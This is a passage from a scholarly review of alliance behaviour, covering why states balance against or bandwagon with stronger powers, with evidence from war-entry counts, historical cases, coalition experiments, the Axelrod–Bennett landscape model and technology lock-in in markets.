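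The comparison also has a selection problem, because all seven states bandwagoned. It can identify conditions they shared, but to learn whether those conditions lead states to bandwagon, we would need to know how many other countries had a hostile neighbour and little American help but kept their distance from China and Russia.

Belarus suggests that explanations of alignment suffer when they leave out domestic politics. For years its president, Alexander Lukashenko, accepted cheap Russian energy while resisting closer union with Russia. In August 2020 huge crowds protested against his claim of re-election. Vladimir Putin offered him police reinforcements and a $1.5 billion loan, and in February 2022 Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarusian territory. This looks like omnibalancing, with the protesters as the main threat. Motin could reply that the crackdown also ended any prospect of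 American help, but the danger at home came first. Motin argues that American pressure for democracy helped push governments such as those of Belarus and Myanmar toward Moscow and Beijing. If David is right, easing that pressure would help only if it also made their rulers feel safer at home.

Armenia has changed most since Motin wrote. It had relied on Russia for protection against Azerbaijan, hosting a Russian base and belonging to a Russian-led military alliance. In September 2023 Azerbaijan seized the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh, a region with an Armenian population, and Russian peacekeepers did not intervene. More than 100,000 Armenians fled. Armenia suspended its participation in the alliance in early 2024, signed a partnership charter with the United States in January 2025, and initialled a peace agreement with Azerbaijan in Washington that August.

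Armenia could reasonably be classed as bandwagoning with Russia for most of the period after 2008, but no longer by 2025. It had not broken with Russia completely, since it still hosted a Russian base and belonged to Russia's customs union. The later part of the change fits Motin's theory, because American involvement was growing and the conflict with Azerbaijan was easing. But Armenia broke with Russia's alliance earlier, when it was in great danger and had no American guarantee. The simplest explanation is that Russia had failed to protect it. Motin's three conditions cover the danger a state faces and the help it can get elsewhere, but not whether the stronger power provides what the weaker state joined it to get.

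### Which conditions lead to fear and which to gain

Lauer, Carter and Motin all find that few states formally side with a power that endangers them, but they agree less about which states do. The best supported condition is a second enemy, since a weak state can tolerate a dangerous partner if a different enemy worries it more. This condition is central to Motin's and David's theories and may explain Carter's finding about external threats. The lack of any other protector also matters in Motin's cases and in Walt's theory. Lauer's European results are consistent with this, though in South America states with more potential allies balanced less.

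Weakness alone is a poor predictor of bandwagoning. In Europe, weak states were less likely to balance but not clearly more likely to bandwagon, and Carter's earlier test found more bandwagoning between near equals. The evidence on domestic strife has improved since 1994, because Carter's later study supports what Larson and David had argued from case studies. But the results of her two tests conflict, and nobody has yet shown that strife matters equally for strong and weak states.

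These conditions mostly concern fear of a foreign army or a coup. None of the statistical tests separates states that wanted spoils from states that wanted safety, so they don't show how often weak states join for profit. Measuring that would require data on what each state claimed or was offered before it signed.

Fragile rulers may still be the easiest followers to recruit. A coalition leader that wants a secure neighbour's army may have to promise that neighbour a province, which the leader must first conquer. A great power may need to send only some weapons, a loan and a few hundred police to keep an insecure president in office, and it can supply these at once and withhold them later if the president becomes disloyal.

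## Counts of who joined wars and how they fared

Entering a war is better evidence of which side a state has chosen than joining a peacetime alliance, because it requires more of the state and is easier to date. An alliance requires little of a government until it is asked to fight. Savic and Shirkey used war entries to test their predictions about when states with different motives join. They took their list of wars since 1816 from the Correlates of War project and looked for every state that entered a war after its first day.

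In 15 cases the state entered because someone had attacked it, as Japan attacked the United States in 1941. Savic and Shirkey set these aside and sorted the other 87 entries by motive:

- A balancing state mainly wanted to preserve the status quo on the issues in the war.
- A state bandwagoning for territory wanted to change the status quo and sought land. Savic and Shirkey put a state here even if it also wanted other rewards.
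- A state bandwagoning for other rewards mainly wanted something like money, arms or the goodwill of a powerful country already in the war.

The table gives the number of entries of each type, followed by wins, losses and draws.

| When the state entered | Balancing | Bandwagoning for territory | Bandwagoning for other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 15 (14–0–1) | 8 (4–4–0) | 3 (2–1–0) |
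| Mid-war | 21 (18–1–2) | 15 (6–9–0) | 22 (7–4–11) |
| Last month | 0 | 2 (2–0–0) | 1 (1–0–0) |
| Total | 36 (32–1–3) | 25 (12–13–0) | 26 (10–5–11) |

Bandwagoning was more common than balancing, by 51 entries to 36, which fits Schweller's view better than Waltz's. But the balancing states did far better. Only one lost, and the three draws all came from the Korean War. States that joined for territory did no better than chance at picking the winner, losing slightly more often than they won.

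Savic and Shirkey suggest that balancing states are often strong enough to turn a war around, while bandwagoning states are usually too weak to affect the result. This may explain why the balancing states won, but it doesn't explain why the bandwagoning states chose so badly, since even a weak state can wait to see who is ahead. Contrary to what Savic and Shirkey expected, among states that joined for territory, those that waited past the first month had a worse record than those that joined at once.

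Their predictions about timing appeared to do better, fitting 75 of the 87 entries. They expected balancing early or mid-war, bandwagoning for territory mid-war or at the end, and bandwagoning for other rewards mid-war. But because they expected all three motives to be common mid-war, the 58 mid-war entries could not have contradicted the predictions. Of the other 29 entries, 17 fit. Eight of the 12 that did not fit were early entries for territory, which they had expected to be rare.

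Nine of the 15 states that balanced in the first month already had an ally in the war, as did five of the eight that joined for territory that early. Only three of the 15 states that joined for territory mid-war had one. Many early entrants were therefore keeping a promise to an ally, while later entrants were more often reacting to the fighting.

### How much depends on a few wars

All 87 entries come from 19 of the more than 90 wars on the list. Shirkey's *Which Wars Spread?* offers a reason for this clustering. Some wars begin because a state fears a rival's growing strength and can't trust it not to use that strength later. These wars tend to be long and fought for large aims, such as destroying the other side's government. Outsiders then have more to fear and more to gain from the result, and the countries at war will offer more in return for help. Shirkey measured this problem by how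 far the balance of capabilities between the original opponents had shifted before the war, and found that wars that followed such shifts were more likely to draw in other states.

The clustering makes the balancing states' record look stronger than it is, because each member of a winning coalition counts as a separate win. The two world wars and the Gulf War of 1990–91 account for 23 of their 32 wins. Without those wars, their record is nine wins, one loss and three draws, which is still very good but is based on few cases.

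The win-loss record of states that joined wars for territory depends heavily on the European part of the Second World War, which Savic and Shirkey count separately from the Pacific war. The European war accounts for four wins and six losses. Without it, these states won eight times and lost seven.

Five states that changed sides during a war appear more than once and account for 11 of the 87 entries. Italy, Romania and Bulgaria each have a loss for joining Germany and a win for later turning against it. France appears three times in the same war. If we keep only each state's first choice in a war, those that joined for territory won eight times and lost 11. Their record ranges from slightly better than even to clearly worse, depending on how we count, and is never close to that of the balancing states.

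A win here means only that the state's side won. Russia's entry in 1914 counts as a win, although its army collapsed and it made a separate peace in March 1918, giving up a huge amount of territory. France's entry in 1939 counts as a win too, despite its defeat the following year. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether a government was wise to join.

### Germany in 1914 and the Gulf coalition

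Savic and Shirkey classify states by what they wanted, not by which side was stronger when they joined. They count Germany in 1914 as a bandwagoning state. The First World War began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia on 28 July, so Germany technically joined a few days later. But Germany led its coalition more than it followed, since it was the strongest member and Austria-Hungary had attacked only after getting a promise of German support.

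France in 1859 is a similar case. It joined Sardinia, a much weaker state, in a war against Austria and received Savoy and Nice. In 1848, revolutionary governments in Modena and Tuscany also joined Sardinia against Austria, which was trying to restore the dukes they had overthrown. Savic and Shirkey say Modena and Tuscany bandwagoned for territory, but the two look more like weak states resisting a strong one.

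Savic and Shirkey's territorial category also combines states that joined out of greed with states that joined out of fear, hoping the winner would leave their own land alone. Its 25 entries are therefore not a count of states that bandwagoned for profit.

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 raises the opposite problem. Savic and Shirkey classify nine of its members as balancing: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Saudi Arabia, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They count Egypt, Morocco and Syria among the states that joined for other rewards. Schweller, however, cites this coalition as an example of piling on. The table shows how the totals change if we classify some members differently.

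| Classification | Balancing | Bandwagoning |
|---|---|---|
| As Savic and Shirkey have it | 36 | 51 |
| All nine Gulf members bandwagoned | 27 | 60 |
| Only Britain, France, Italy and Canada bandwagoned in the Gulf | 32 | 55 |
| Eleven smaller members of the Korean War coalition balanced | 47 | 40 |

Reclassifying all nine Gulf members goes too far. The United States organised the coalition, and Saudi Arabia had an Iraqi army on its border. Oman, Qatar and the Emirates also had reason to fear a neighbour that had just annexed Kuwait. The four distant allies are more plausible cases of piling on, since they faced no Iraqi invasion and joined a side that was very likely to win. But they too had an interest in Gulf oil and in showing that countries can't annex their neighbours.

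The Korean War matters more because it can reverse the result. Savic and Shirkey say the United States and Britain were balancing when they defended South Korea, but 11 others on the same side, including Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, joined for rewards. Many of these governments would have said that they too were resisting communist aggression. If we believe them and count them as balancers, balancing becomes more common than bandwagoning.

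The balancing states had the better record, and if all nine Gulf members are moved to the other category, the remaining balancers still have 23 wins, one loss and three draws. The evidence that states entering a war to defend the status quo usually ended up on the winning side is therefore stronger than the evidence about which behaviour is more common.

### Why followers of the United States fought for other rewards

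Of the 26 states that joined for rewards other than territory, 23 joined coalitions led by the United States. All but one of the 26 entered in 1944 or later. Savic and Shirkey connect this to the norm against conquest that took hold after the Second World War. Because coalition leaders can no longer easily give followers territory, they have to offer other rewards.

The United States was in the best position to reward states for joining its coalitions. It had more money and advanced weapons than any other state, and its protection was very valuable. Turkey sent a brigade to Korea in 1950 and joined NATO less than two years later, though it had strategic value to the alliance anyway. To reward Egypt for its part in the Gulf War, the United States cancelled about $7 billion of Egyptian military debt. Syria got money from the Gulf monarchies and more freedom to act in Lebanon.

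Only eight of the 23 states were on the winning side, while 11 fought to a draw in Korea and four lost in Vietnam. The states' rewards didn't depend on victory, so they had less reason to worry about who would win.

Fewer than 23 separate decisions favoured the United States, since 11 of the 23 came from a single effort to recruit members for the Korean coalition. The United States also led most of the large war coalitions after 1945, so states had few other leaders to join.

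The three exceptions are Sardinia, Mongolia and Saudi Arabia. Sardinia joined Britain and France in the Crimean War in 1855, partly to gain their goodwill for its ambitions in Italy. Mongolia followed the Soviet Union into war against Japan in 1945, but as a Soviet satellite it had little choice. Saudi Arabia joined Egypt and Syria against Israel in 1973. Sardinia and Mongolia, like the American followers, had joined leading powers.

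### States and bargains that the count leaves out

The Correlates of War project lists only states that fight, so Savic and Shirkey's count leaves out Turkey's declaration of war in February 1945 and those of the other governments that rushed to meet the deadline for the United Nations conference. This is one reason they found only three cases of a state joining a war in its last month, although Schweller thinks most major wars end with states joining the winning side.

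Their one-month limit is another reason. Romania and Bulgaria turned against Germany in August and September 1944, when it was plainly losing, but both count as entering mid-war because the war in Europe lasted about eight more months.

The counts also omit some of the best examples of bandwagoning for profit. Bulgaria and Serbia agreed in advance to divide Ottoman land, but they fought in the First Balkan War from the beginning, so they do not count as joining it late. Hungary took part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 without entering a war. The Soviet Union occupied eastern Poland in September 1939 under its pact with Germany, but Savic and Shirkey list it in the European war only as a victim of the German attack in 1941. They note that it had been bandwagoning before the attack, but their list does not record how badly that bandwagoning failed.

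These omissions make bandwagoning for profit look less common than it was, but excluding states that stayed out of wars makes it look more common. In October 1940 Hitler met Francisco Franco, the Spanish dictator, at Hendaye on the Franco-Spanish border. Franco wanted French Morocco and other colonies, along with large supplies of food and arms. Hitler would not promise him French territory because the French might then stop defending it against Britain, and Spain never entered the war. A count of only the states that joined does not measure how often an offer of spoils failed, or how many governments never wanted one.

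Savic and Shirkey also had to choose one main motive for each state, knowing how its war had turned out. A historian who knows what a state gained may too easily conclude that it fought for that gain. They say that Japan joined in 1914 for territory, and it did take Germany's base in China and several German islands in the Pacific, but it also had an alliance with Britain. They classify Britain and France as balancing states in the same war, although the two divided German colonies and Ottoman provinces between them afterward. Savic and Shirkey acknowledge that only detailed case studies could establish what leaders were thinking.

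### Returning favours

In *Correlates of political alignment*, Rudkevich (2014) assembled data on every potential intervention in existing wars, in sanctions, and in militarised disputes, where states threaten or use force without necessarily going to war. *Three is a Crowd*, an article from the same research, uses data for 1816–1999. The data include states that could have joined but did not, so researchers can compare them with those that did.

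Rudkevich's explanation is reciprocity. Rulers support those who supported them before, oppose those who opposed them, and rarely change sides from one conflict to the next. They also avoid siding with governments that are unstable or don't represent their people, because these are less likely to last long enough to return the favour. Help counts for more if it required sacrifice and was plainly visible, so a ruler who sent troops can expect more in return than one who made a sympathetic speech.

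He tested the parts about reciprocity and types of government statistically, and then studied how the former Soviet states aligned after 1991. His findings fit Starr's earlier count, in which few wartime partners later fought each other. They also suggest that the well-known cases are misleading because most states change sides less readily. Italy, Romania and Japan, for example, fought beside Britain and France in the First World War and against them in the Second.

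Reciprocity may be a form of profit, since a government that helps now does so to gain support later. But it leads to a different prediction from Schweller's about whom states will follow. If governments mainly return old favours, a rising power with few past friends will not attract many followers just by winning. It would have to offer enough to outweigh its neighbours' existing ties. Comparing the two explanations directly would require knowing both what each side offered and who had helped whom.

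### Alliances on land and at sea

Bandwagoning is much rarer in counts of peacetime alliances than in counts of war entries. Lauer found about 13 years of balancing for every year of bandwagoning in Europe and South America, Carter found only a few alliances with aggressors in her first test, and *Bandwagoning in International Relations* calls bandwagoning rare among the neighbours of China and Russia. Much of the difference comes from definitions. All three looked for states that sided with a power that threatened them, whereas Savic and Shirkey also counted states that faced no threat.

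The kind of power a leading state has may matter too. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared Europe, where the strongest states were land powers with large armies, with the global maritime system, where the leaders were trading powers with large navies, such as the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and later the United States. They asked how often the other great powers allied against the leader in each system over the past five centuries, and how this changed as power became more concentrated.

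"Balancing on Land and at Sea" found that great powers often formed coalitions against a dominant state in Europe but did so much less in the maritime system. When power at sea was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. Alliances with the leading sea power were larger and more frequent than alliances against it.

Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what armies and navies can do. An army can cross a border, occupy a country and replace its government. A leading sea power mostly wants access to markets, and it can dominate trade without ruling other great powers. They quote the English writer Norman Angell, who argued in 1915 that British sea power, unlike German militarism, "does not encroach on social and political freedom". Many people in Britain's colonies would have disagreed with Angell, but Levy and Thompson's argument concerns relations among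 great powers.

Levy and Thompson give three reasons for a great power to ally with the strongest sea power. It may want help against a dominant land power or an old rival, hope to benefit from the sea power's trade, or expect a share of the spoils in a coming war. The last two reasons are close to bandwagoning for profit, but the first is balancing by Walt's definition. The Western European states that allied with the United States in 1949 had both security and economic reasons. A count of alliances can show that states allied with the strongest sea power, but not why they did.

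These results may help explain why so many states in Savic and Shirkey's data followed the United States. It is the leading sea power as well as a generous patron, so states may have followed it partly because it threatened them less than a similarly strong land power would have. If so, another country could match its spending and still attract fewer followers, particularly if it had a large army on their borders.

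Shared interests are another possible explanation for alliances that a count based on strength would record as bandwagoning. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Sweeney and Fritz, 2004) explains great-power alliances by what the states want, as Schweller does. If two states ally because they agree about most disputes, one will usually be stronger, so the weaker one can appear to have followed strength. Testing whether strength attracted it would require comparing it with states that had similar interests but whose potential partner was weaker.

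### Balancing failures over a longer history

Most of the evidence about balancing comes from modern Europe, where no state conquered the rest for long. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) asked whether other systems of states worked the same way. They drew on eight case studies of balancing and its failure, collected in *Balance of Power in World History* (2007). The cases include Assyria's rise in the ancient Middle East, Rome's in the Mediterranean and the unification of China by the state of Qin. For each case, they examined whether states balanced against a rising power and whether one state came to dominate the system.

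The researchers found that dominant powers formed regularly and often lasted in the eight cases they studied. Where no dominant power formed, balancing was usually not the main reason. This is strong evidence against the idea that any system of independent states will tend to produce a balance of power. But eight cases are too few to give a reliable frequency, and the researchers chose them for what they could reveal about balancing rather than at random.

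A failure of balancing also doesn't mean that states bandwagoned. Rome could have become dominant because its victims hoped somebody else would stop it, underestimated it until too late, or fought hard and lost. The result is evidence against Waltz, but it doesn't show how many states joined Rome for gain.

In China, at least, the rising power used the promise of land to divide its opponents. According to the historian Sima Qian, Qin's envoy Zhang Yi offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land in 313 BCE if he would break his alliance with the state of Qi. The king did so, but when he sent someone to collect the land, Zhang Yi said he had promised only six *li*. Chu attacked Qin in anger and lost badly, and Qin annexed it ninety years later. The story may be embellished, but it illustrates how a leader can benefit from offering spoils without delivering them, because Qin needed only to break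 up the opposing coalition.

In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, Daniel Nexon reviews the evidence from this research and three other books on the balance of power. He concludes that the evidence refutes strong versions of the theory. He thinks a weaker version is defensible only if it separates the pressures Waltz described from the outcome he predicted. States might feel pressure to resist a rising power in every period, yet fail to form a coalition strong enough to stop it.

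## Laboratory experiments and simulations of choosing sides

Historians can rarely tell whether strength itself attracted a follower, because the strong state's location, government and enemies may also have influenced the choice. In an experiment or a simulation, researchers can set the strength of each side and see how people choose when little else differs.

### Caplow's theory of three players

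Much of this work goes back to the sociologist Theodore Caplow, who in 1956 tried to predict which two members of a group of three would combine against the third. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, lists Caplow's assumptions. Stronger members try to control weaker ones, and everyone would rather control two others than one, and one than none. The strength of a pair is the sum of its members' strengths. A strong member who tries to force a weaker one into a bad partnership will provoke an opposing partnership.

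Suppose A has a strength of 3, while B and C have 2 each. If B joins A, they control C, but A also dominates B. If B joins C, the two are equals and together control A. C faces the same choice, so Caplow expected B and C to combine. Waltz later gave a similar reason for joining the weaker coalition.

Shenoy turned this reasoning into a score. Each member of a winning pair controls the player left out, and the stronger member of the pair also controls the weaker one. A player's score is the number of others they control, divided by the total for all three players.

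| Pair that forms | Scores when strengths are 3, 2 and 2 | Scores when strengths are 4, 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 2/3, B 1/3 | A 2/3, B 1/3 |
| A and C | A 2/3, C 1/3 | A 2/3, C 1/3 |
| B and C | B 1/2, C 1/2 | B 2/3, C 1/3 |

When A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, C gets the same score with either partner. B would rather have C than A as a partner, so A also seeks C. Caplow therefore expected C to join one of them, but thought his assumptions could not determine which.

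Caplow expected the weak to combine only in some cases. If A, B and C have strengths of 2, 1 and 1, B and C together can only match A, so each does better by joining A. If the strengths are 3, 1 and 1, A can beat B and C combined and needs neither. He thought that B or C could then join A only by finding some other inducement. Savic and Shirkey similarly concluded that very strong challengers have little reason to share their gains.

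### Why the strongest player was left out

The psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's theory in *An Experimental Study of Coalitions in the Triad* (1957). They had thirty groups of three male students race counters along a board. On each roll of a die, every counter moved the number rolled times its owner's weight, so the player with the largest weight was certain to win if everyone played alone. But two players could combine their weights at any time if they first agreed on how to split the 100-point prize. Each group played 18 games with six different sets of weights.

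With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the strongest player was in fewer than 30% of the winning pairs, while each of the others was in about 86%. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, about two thirds of the pairs consisted of the two weaker players. Psychologists call this result "strength is weakness".

In both versions any two players could beat the third, so a weight of 4 gave its owner no more ways to win than a weight of 2. Harold Kelley and John Arrowood suspected that players had not understood this because the weights kept changing. In 1960 they had groups play between 10 and 70 games with the same weights of 4, 3 and 2. At first the two weakest players still allied most often, but by the last few games the three possible pairs formed almost equally often. Vinacke objected that people who play the same opponents repeatedly may change partners out of boredom, or gang up on whoever is ahead.

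*Strength is still a weakness in coalition formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by having each group play once, in a game that nobody could win alone. Three landowners held 4, 3 and 2 acres, and a developer would pay €100,000 for any 5 acres. Any two of them could sell once they agreed how to divide the money. The researchers ran the game in a psychology laboratory and again online.

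| Pair that formed | Laboratory (52 groups) | Online (80 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 acres and 2 acres | 35 | 52 |
| 4 acres and 2 acres | 15 | 22 |
| 4 acres and 3 acres | 2 | 6 |

The weakest players nearly always got into a pair, and the strongest were left out about two thirds of the time. The researchers' explanation is that people think fair shares are proportional to what each partner brings. Under that rule, the owner of 2 acres would get €40,000 from a sale with the 3-acre owner but only about €33,000 from a sale with the 4-acre owner, even though the extra acre adds nothing to the price. In a further survey, people asked to bargain for a small political party expected the largest party to keep about 62% of the money in its first offer, and the other small party to keep about 53%.

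The strongest players got into a pair more often when they asked for less. Across the two experiments, they did so in 20 of the 32 groups where their first offer claimed less than the middle player's, 17 of the 72 where it claimed more, and 8 of the 28 where the two offers claimed the same. Strong players who made generous offers may have differed in other ways too, but the pattern is what one would expect if followers chose whoever offered them the best terms.

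Weak players may also have been too pessimistic about dealing with the strongest player. In the laboratory, the weakest player received about €46,000 on average in a deal with the strongest and €43,000 in a deal with the middle player. Online, the two amounts were almost the same. These averages somewhat overstate how generous the strongest players were, because those who demanded too much usually got no deal and so were not counted.

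These results pose a problem for both Waltz and Schweller. Most players joined the weaker side, as Waltz would expect, but they did so for profit and had no reason to fear for their safety. In Schweller's theory, states that bandwagon for profit join the stronger side because it is likelier to win, but in this game every pair was certain to win. If the weakest player expects 40% of the spoils from the middle player and 33% from the strongest, the strongest is the better partner only if it raises the chance of victory by more than a fifth, for example from 60% to above 72%.

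A strong partner might also make the prize larger. Wissink and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Samuel Komorita and others in which pairs with more resources won larger prizes. Strong players joined more pairs when their lead was modest, but not when it was large.

### Accepting that the leader gains more

A jackal has to accept that the state it follows will usually take more. Suppose a follower can choose among three bargains: 8 for itself and 16 for the leader, 5 for each, or 4 for itself and 1 for the leader. A follower that cares about its absolute gain chooses the first, one that wants equality chooses the second, and one that cares about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its partner, chooses the third. If most governments cared about relative gains in this way, leaders would find few jackals.

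Realists tend to assume that relative gains matter a great deal, while their liberal critics tend to assume that absolute gains often matter more. In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) tested these assumptions on individuals and found that neither held in general. How much people cared about relative gains depended on their beliefs, who the other party was and the situation. Some people consistently applied another rule, such as equality. Others switched between rules, comparing their result with the other party's when they stood to gain but focusing on their own when they faced a loss.

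A later survey experiment, *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, found something similar during the trade dispute between China and the United States. People wanted their own country to gain more when both stood to gain from trade, but that concern no longer raised support for the deal when the other country was losing.

People in these studies were most inclined to compare their outcomes with the other party's when both were gaining, as two partners dividing a conquest would be. That counts against the idea that followers will readily accept a small share. But the identity of the other party also mattered, so a state might accept a lopsided split with a friendly leader that it would refuse from a rival. A follower trying to avoid a loss may be easier to satisfy, in which case frightened states would join for a smaller reward than greedy ones.

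The landowners cared less about equal shares. The weakest of them asked for only about 42% of the money in their first offers, although they had as many possible partners as anyone else. They seem to have accepted that someone with more land should get more money, even when the land was useless. Governments may hold similar ideas about what a great power deserves, though a student in a laboratory gives up very little by asking for a smaller share.

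### Taking sides in a larger group

With only three players, one choice settles the outcome, but a bandwagon in the everyday sense needs a crowd. *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment* studied eight-player groups in which any two players might fight over a resource worth real money. The others took sides, and whoever had more supporters won. Players ranked their loyalties to everyone else in the group, and in each dispute they automatically backed the disputant they had ranked higher.

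Players quickly formed alliances, and did so more when they could see one another's loyalties. When they could not communicate, few backed whoever already had the most support. When they could send public messages, some groups agreed in advance to share the gains equally by taking turns winning, and all lined up on the same side to avoid the losses from a fight. Counting only who joined the larger side would not distinguish this from bandwagoning.

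### The landscape model

In *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993), Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett asked whether simple information about pairs of countries could predict how Europe would divide in the Second World War. The 17 countries they included were five major powers and the countries that had defence or neutrality pacts with them.

Each pair of countries gets a score for how well the two should get along. Similar religions and types of government raise it, while ethnic conflict, a border dispute or a recent war lowers it. All five factors count equally. Each country also has a size, based on its population, industry and armed forces.

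The model then divides the countries into two blocs. A country's frustration is

*F*ᵢ = Σ *s*ⱼ*p*ᵢⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ

*s*ⱼ is the size of another country *j*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the pair's score, positive for friends and negative for enemies. *d*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the two countries are in different blocs and 0 if they are in the same one. Being separated from a large friend therefore adds a lot of frustration, and being separated from a large enemy removes a lot.

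A small state that minimizes its frustration will bandwagon with the larger of two powers it likes equally, but balance against the larger of two it dislikes equally. Suppose the powers have sizes 50 and 30. If the state likes both, with a score of 1 for each, joining the larger leaves it with a frustration of 30 and joining the smaller leaves it with 50, so it joins the larger. If it dislikes both, with a score of −1 for each, the frustrations are −30 and −50, so it joins the smaller.

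In *Axelrod and Bennett's model of competing bimodal coalitions*, each country in the simulation moves to the other bloc if doing so would reduce its frustration. Axelrod and Bennett call the total frustration, weighted by country size, the energy. Because friendship and enmity are mutual in the model, each move lowers the energy, so switching eventually stops at an arrangement where no country would gain by moving alone. If each possible arrangement is pictured as a point on a landscape, with energy as its height, the countries move downhill into a valley, and which valley they reach can depend on where they started.

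With data from 1936, the landscape had only two valleys. In one, most of Europe lined up against the Soviet Union. The other closely matched the war:

- Britain, France, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Denmark, Greece and Yugoslavia were on one side.
- Germany, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Portugal were on the other.

The simulation misplaces only Poland and Portugal. There are 65,536 ways to divide 17 countries into two blocs, and 154 of them misplace at most two countries. Two random guesses would include one this accurate about once in 200 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

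However, some of the model's success has little to do with choosing an ally. Axelrod and Bennett inferred sides from who invaded or declared war on whom. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania count as correct predictions for the German side because the Soviet Union occupied them, though their governments had not chosen Germany. The prediction for the Soviet Union counts as correct because it ended the war fighting Germany. But it shared conquests with Germany from August 1939 to June 1941, and the model does not account for such a change of side.

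Portugal's misplacement is easier to correct. The original model forces every country into a bloc, so it rules out hiding. In *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players*, Hatamian let countries stay neutral and, separately, accounted for the distance between them. Either change moved Portugal out of the German camp. Both are reasonable, but it is easier to choose a useful correction once the error is known.

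The landscape model leaves out spoils and any estimate of who will win. It still predicts alignments well from information about quarrels, religion and types of government, which suggests that much of the alignment in Europe could form without any state trying to join the winning side. This fits Schweller's view that states look for partners with compatible goals. It also supports his liberal critics, because regime type is one of the five factors. The model scores a border dispute the same whether a state covets land or fears losing it.

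Researchers now also use language models to play states in diplomacy games, but no such simulation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether the models join the stronger side.

### How far the games resemble war

The stakes in these experiments were small. Two landowners in the laboratory had €10 of real money to divide, and pairs online had $5. In some older three-player games, a larger cash prize and a chance to negotiate with both opponents before choosing a partner made the three possible pairs more equally common. The preference for a weak partner may therefore be partly a habit that people drop when they have a reason to think harder.

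The landowners' bargains were also enforceable, since the computer paid each partner the agreed share. Ivan Preston used a race game like Vinacke and Arkoff's to study coalitions that players could leave. He expected competitive players in weak positions to be drawn to the strongest partner available, even though they would do better with each other. He also expected them to correct this mistake with experience. If he was right, bandwagoning should be more common where agreements are temporary. The formal models imply the opposite, because a follower that doubts the leader's promise of spoils is less willing to join early. Both could be true if players overlook this danger until they gain experience.

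A landowner who chose a bad partner lost a few euros, and nobody could use the proceeds of a sale to seize a partner's land later. The game therefore left out both Waltz's main reason for avoiding the strong and the usual reason for capitulating to them. A closer test would let the winning pair keep its gains for a second round in which the stronger partner could attack the weaker. Ke, Konrad and Morath's experiment included such a fight, but the players did not choose their allies.

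The landowner game also ended as soon as two players agreed, so nobody could wait to see who was winning. Bandwagoning depends on being able to wait, so to study it, experimenters would have to let a contest run for several rounds, show everyone the score, and offer latecomers a smaller share.

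## Markets that tip to one standard

Buyers choosing between competing technologies arrive one after another and can see which side is ahead before deciding whether to join it, which the players in these experiments mostly could not do. If buyers prefer whatever more people already use, an early lead can grow until nearly every newcomer makes the same choice. Economists call this tipping. Schweller describes the same positive feedback among states, but researchers have worked out more exactly what drives and stops it in markets.

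### Network effects

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe three sources of this effect. A telephone gains value directly, because each new subscriber is one more person to call. A computer gains value indirectly, because programmers write more software for machines that many people own. A car gains value through repair service, and foreign carmakers at first sold less partly because buyers knew that few garages could service an unfamiliar brand.

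The important number is how many people use compatible products, which may be more or fewer than one firm's customers. Any record player could play an ordinary stereo record, so owners had no reason to care which brand of player was popular. Quadraphonic discs played only on machines that used the same technology, so owners of those machines had to hope that others would buy the same kind.

Network effects are one kind of increasing returns, which occur when something becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Increasing returns can also arise when engineers improve a machine as they gain experience with it. The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *Increasing Returns*, contrasts them with hydroelectric power. Norway has a limited number of good dam sites, and once builders have used the best ones, the next cost more. As a result, hydroelectricity and oil share the energy market.

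### How a chance lead becomes permanent

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a simple model of two technologies with increasing returns. Four leading journals rejected the paper before the *Economic Journal* published a version of it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

An example with made-up numbers shows how the model works. Two new standards, A and B, go on sale. Half the buyers prefer A by 3 units of value, and half prefer B by 3. Each existing user of a standard adds 0.1 to its value for the next buyer. Buyers arrive in random order and choose once. Anyone who finds the two equally good follows their own taste.

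At first, everyone chooses the product they like better. If A gets 20 users ahead, its larger network is worth an extra 2, which is not enough to win over someone who prefers B. But at a lead of 31 it is worth an extra 3.1, and even that person chooses A. This raises the lead to 32, so every later buyer chooses A too.

Until one side gets that far ahead, A's lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. One standard is certain to win eventually, after an average of 961 buyers. The table shows A's chance of winning.

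| A's lead over B | Chance that A takes the market |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 30 | 98% |

More than a third of the time, one side will lead by at least 10 after the first 100 buyers, purely because of the order in which people happened to arrive.

Luck matters this much only because the two groups of buyers are the same size. A's chance of winning from an even start rises to 78% if 51% of buyers prefer it, 92% if 52% do, and more than 99% if 55% do. Luck matters more when network effects are stronger. If each user adds 0.3 instead of 0.1, a lead of 11 decides the winner, and the standard that 55% of buyers prefer wins only about 90% of the time.

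Arthur also shows that the worse standard may win even without luck. Suppose all buyers are alike. The first would get 5 from A and 4 from B, and each user adds 0.01 to the value of A or 0.05 to the value of B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone else. After 100 purchases, A is worth 6 to the next buyer. B would have been worth 9 if everyone had chosen it, but with no users it is still worth only 4.

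Increasing returns do not always produce a single winner. If the benefit of extra users levels off before it outweighs differences in taste, both competing technologies survive. Both may also survive because users need different things. Arthur points out that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market into the 1920s because the ring was more efficient but the mule could handle a wider range of cotton.

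### When expectations are enough

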